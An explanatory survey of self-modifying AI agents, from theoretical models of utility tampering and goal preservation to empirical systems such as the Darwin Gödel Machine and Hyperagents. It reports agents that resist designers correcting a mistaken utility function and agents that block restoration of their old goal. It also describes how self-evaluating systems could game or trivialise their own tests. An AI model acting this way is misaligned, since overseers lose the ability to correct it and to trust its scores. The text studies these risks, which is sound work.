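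Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a program that plays chess through a text interface. Because of a bug in the interface, one command changes the program's utility function so that it equals 1 whatever happens on the board. Suppose each step is a whole game, a win originally has a utility of 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. Suppose also that the program wins 60% of its games with the original utility function and 10% with the new one. It can enter the command without affecting the current game.

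An agent that keeps its goal has an expected utility of 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6 on all three calculations. The hedonistic agent values the swap at 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 because every future game will count as a perfect success. The ignorant agent values the swap at 6 because it expects to keep playing well. The realistic agent values the swap at 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1.5 because it expects 0.6 from the present game and careless play afterwards.

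| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of swapping it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Swaps |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 | Keeps |

Everitt and colleagues prove general versions of all three results. For a hedonistic agent, adopting a utility function that is 1 everywhere is always optimal, because it achieves the highest possible value, $1/(1-\gamma)$. Such an agent might then care only about surviving and stopping anyone from restoring its old goal, though it might also become indifferent to being switched off.

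An ignorant agent values an action the same regardless of any change to the agent that comes with it, so it has no reason to damage itself or to avoid doing so. A planetary rover of this kind might drive into a rock and break its own computer. The model counts this as self-modification because it changes how the rover will act.

A realistic agent whose first policy is optimal will only adopt policies that also act optimally by its original utility function. Unlike in Hibbard's result, the agent can change itself when two options tie, so it may make harmless changes, including to what it would do in situations it will never reach.

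The hedonistic agent judges every rewrite by its present standard, even though it looks like a counterexample. The standard that selects its actions is the whole formula, which counts whatever value a later utility function returns, so the swap is the best move available. Miller and colleagues similarly conclude that if a machine tampers with the memory unit where it records its progress towards some goal, its real goal was always the number in the unit, and people were mistaken about it. To predict what a program will do to itself, we have to find whatever selects its rewrites, which may not be the part its designers labelled "utility function".

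Everitt and colleagues point out that designers don't always want an agent to perform well by its original utility function. If they made a mistake in that function, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they planned to teach the agent by replacing its utility function as it learned, it may rewrite itself to stop learning. The sandwich drone avoids this because one formula covers everything it might learn. An agent designed to try random actions may remove the code that makes it do so, because random actions usually lower its expected utility. The theorem also covers only the utility function, not the observations that go into it, so a realistic agent may still use a delusion box.

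### When changing the goal pays

Everitt and colleagues assume that the environment doesn't react to the agent's changes to itself. That assumption fails when people or other machines can read the agent's utility function and decide how to treat it. Omohundro had already pointed out that an agent might add a taste for revenge to its utility function to deter attackers, as long as the attackers could see that the change was real.

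Miller and colleagues describe a game in which Alice can be nice or mean to a machine. Suppose the machine's utility is 10 if she is nice and 2 if she is mean. The machine promises her a reward for being nice, but giving it to her would lower the machine's utility by 3. Once she has been nice, the machine does better by keeping the reward, since its utility is then 10 instead of 7. Alice foresees this and is mean, so the machine ends up with a utility of 2.

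Suppose the machine now adds to its utility function a penalty of 5 for breaking a promise, and Alice can see the new code. After she has been nice, breaking the promise would score 10 − 5 = 5 and keeping it would score 7, so the machine will pay. It is therefore safe for Alice to be nice. The machine then gets 7 instead of 2 by its original utility function, so it has a reason to make the change. It also won't change back after Alice has been nice, because it would make that decision using the new function, which still includes the penalty.

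The change helps the machine only if Alice can see it. The machine must also depend on others, and Miller and colleagues accept that one powerful enough to ignore everybody else would keep its goal. A machine that plays many such games might get the same benefit from a reputation for honesty. Miller and colleagues suggest that fierce competition could eventually push very different machines towards nearly the same utility function, one suited to survival. But they offer no formal model of this, and the example with Alice shows only that a machine might add a term to its utility function.

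An agent can also lose its goal through small mistakes. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek et al., 2021) ext
ends Everitt and colleagues' model to agents that reason imperfectly. It shows that if an agent doesn't always choose the best action, self-modification can make its performance deteriorate exponentially over time. Other flaws, such as a slightly wrong utility function or an inaccurate model of the world, did not cause this kind of deterioration.

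The chess program illustrates how the damage grows. Suppose it reasons realistically but overlooks any difference in value smaller than 0.01. It considers a rewrite that would take effect after 61 games and make it lose every game from then on. The loss will be worth 6 when the rewrite takes effect, but today it is worth only 0.9⁶¹ × 6, or about 0.0097, so the program may accept the rewrite. A program that couldn't rewrite itself would choose again before each game, and after 61 games it would notice a loss of 6 immediately.

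Even a program that reasons without mistakes may have difficulty trusting a successor. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) consider an agent that acts only when it can prove that its action serves its goal. To build a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same axioms, the agent needs a general assurance that anything these axioms prove is true, because it can't check all of the successor's future actions in advance.

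Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, rules this out. If a consistent system of this kind can prove "if I can prove $S$, then $S$ is true", then it can already prove $S$. The agent therefore can't prove the general statement about its own axioms. It could prove that a weaker set of axioms is reliable and give those to its successor, but each generation would then need weaker axioms than the last and could prove less. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the problem, but they consider these partial solutions and leave open how an agent that reasons with probabilities should decide. The problem matters for Gödel machines because their proofs have to cover whatever later versions will prove and do. It matters less for simple rewrites, because a program can show that a faster subroutine returns the same results as the old one by analysing only the subroutine.

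### Programs that rewrite themselves in practice

No one has built a useful Gödel machine, because proving that a change to a complicated program will help is nearly always impossible. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proofs with tests. Their system, the DGM, starts with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to read, write and run code. The agent can edit its own code but not the language model.

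In each round, the DGM picks an agent from an archive. That agent examines the logs of its test results, proposes a new feature, and adds it to a copy of its code. The copy then takes coding tests and joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. The DGM is more likely to pick agents that score well and have few descendants, but every agent in the archive has some chance of being picked.

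After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of its tasks on SWE-bench, a collection of problems from real software projects, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, the share rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves better editing tools and begun making several attempts and choosing the best. The evolved agent still did better when the researchers replaced the original language model with a newer one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scoring 59.5% compared with 19% for the first agent.

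Unlike a Gödel machine, the DGM keeps changes that make an agent worse. Twice in the SWE-bench run, an agent scored lower than its parent but had descendants that beat all of their predecessors. When the researchers removed the archive and always built on the latest version, bad changes made further progress harder. When they had the original agent write every change, progress soon tapered off.

None of these agents needs a utility function in its own code. The researchers set the standard of improvement by choosing the tests and the rule for picking parents, and the agents can't edit either. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) makes the same division, treating the agents' code and the archive as parts that can change and the language model and test results as outside resources. The researchers' role resembles that of the person who keeps the best copy of the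 bit-flipper, but unlike the bit-flipper, these agents see their results and make deliberate changes.

A high score now doesn't guarantee that an agent will produce good descendants. The Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore judges an agent by the performance of its whole line of descent, as *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes. This is closer to Schmidhuber's condition, which credits a rewrite with everything that follows from it. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the machine's designers proved that, under certain assumptions, a system that knew the true value of this measure could simulate a Gödel machine. A real system has to estimate that value from the descendants it has seen.

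*Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) changes the evidence an agent sees before it rewrites its code. Earlier systems typically showed an agent one of its recent failures on a single task. In this system, an agent can also compare its attempts at several tasks, or compare its attempt at a task with another agent's.

The DGM also assumes that an agent that gets better at coding tests will get better at improving itself, because its agents rewrite themselves by programming. This assumption fails outside programming, since getting better at writing poetry doesn't make an agent better at rewriting its code. The DGM's instructions for finding improvements are also fixed, and the researchers wrote them for coding. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put the procedure for making improvements into the code that the agents can edit.

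They tested this on two tasks besides coding. In one, an agent predicted whether a conference had accepted a research paper. In the other, it wrote reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot, and its score depended on how well the trained robot performed. The table gives the median test score over five runs.

| System | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0 | 0.060 |
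| Original DGM | 0 | 0 |
| DGM with instructions rewritten by hand for each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed improvement procedure | 0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The first agent scored 0 on paper decisions because it answered in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from learning the format. The difference between hyperagents and the hand-adapted DGM was not statistically significant. On coding, hyperagents did about as well as the original DGM. There is therefore strong evidence that an editable improvement procedure can replace human adaptation to a new task, but weak evidence that it does better.

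The improvement procedures that evolved on these tasks also worked on a new task, grading solutions to difficult mathematics problems. The researchers prevented them from changing further, and the procedures still raised the median score from 0 to 0.630 in 50 rounds, while the original procedure did not raise it. Transferring only the procedure worked almost as well as transferring the whole agent.

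Some hyperagents wrote code to track their scores over time and kept notes on which versions to build on. In one set of notes, an agent judged that a version that was right 61% of the time had the "best balance", although another version had reached 63% by rejecting too many papers. The agent proposed combining the strengths of both. These agents had begun to plan changes using their own criteria, but scores on the researchers' tests still determined which agents were likely to become parents.

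The hyperagents could not change the tests or, in the main experiments, the rule for picking parents. *Hyperagents* describes this as both a limit on self-modification and a source of stability and safety. The researchers hid the final test questions from the agents so they could not learn the answers, but an agent could still find ways to score well in training without getting better at the task. The researchers have begun experiments in which the system improves its own rule for picking parents, and they suggest letting future versions change how they evaluate themselves. If such a system also used its new tests to judge whether changing them had been an improvement, it could get a perfect score by making the tests trivial, much as the hedonistic chess program sets its utility to 1.
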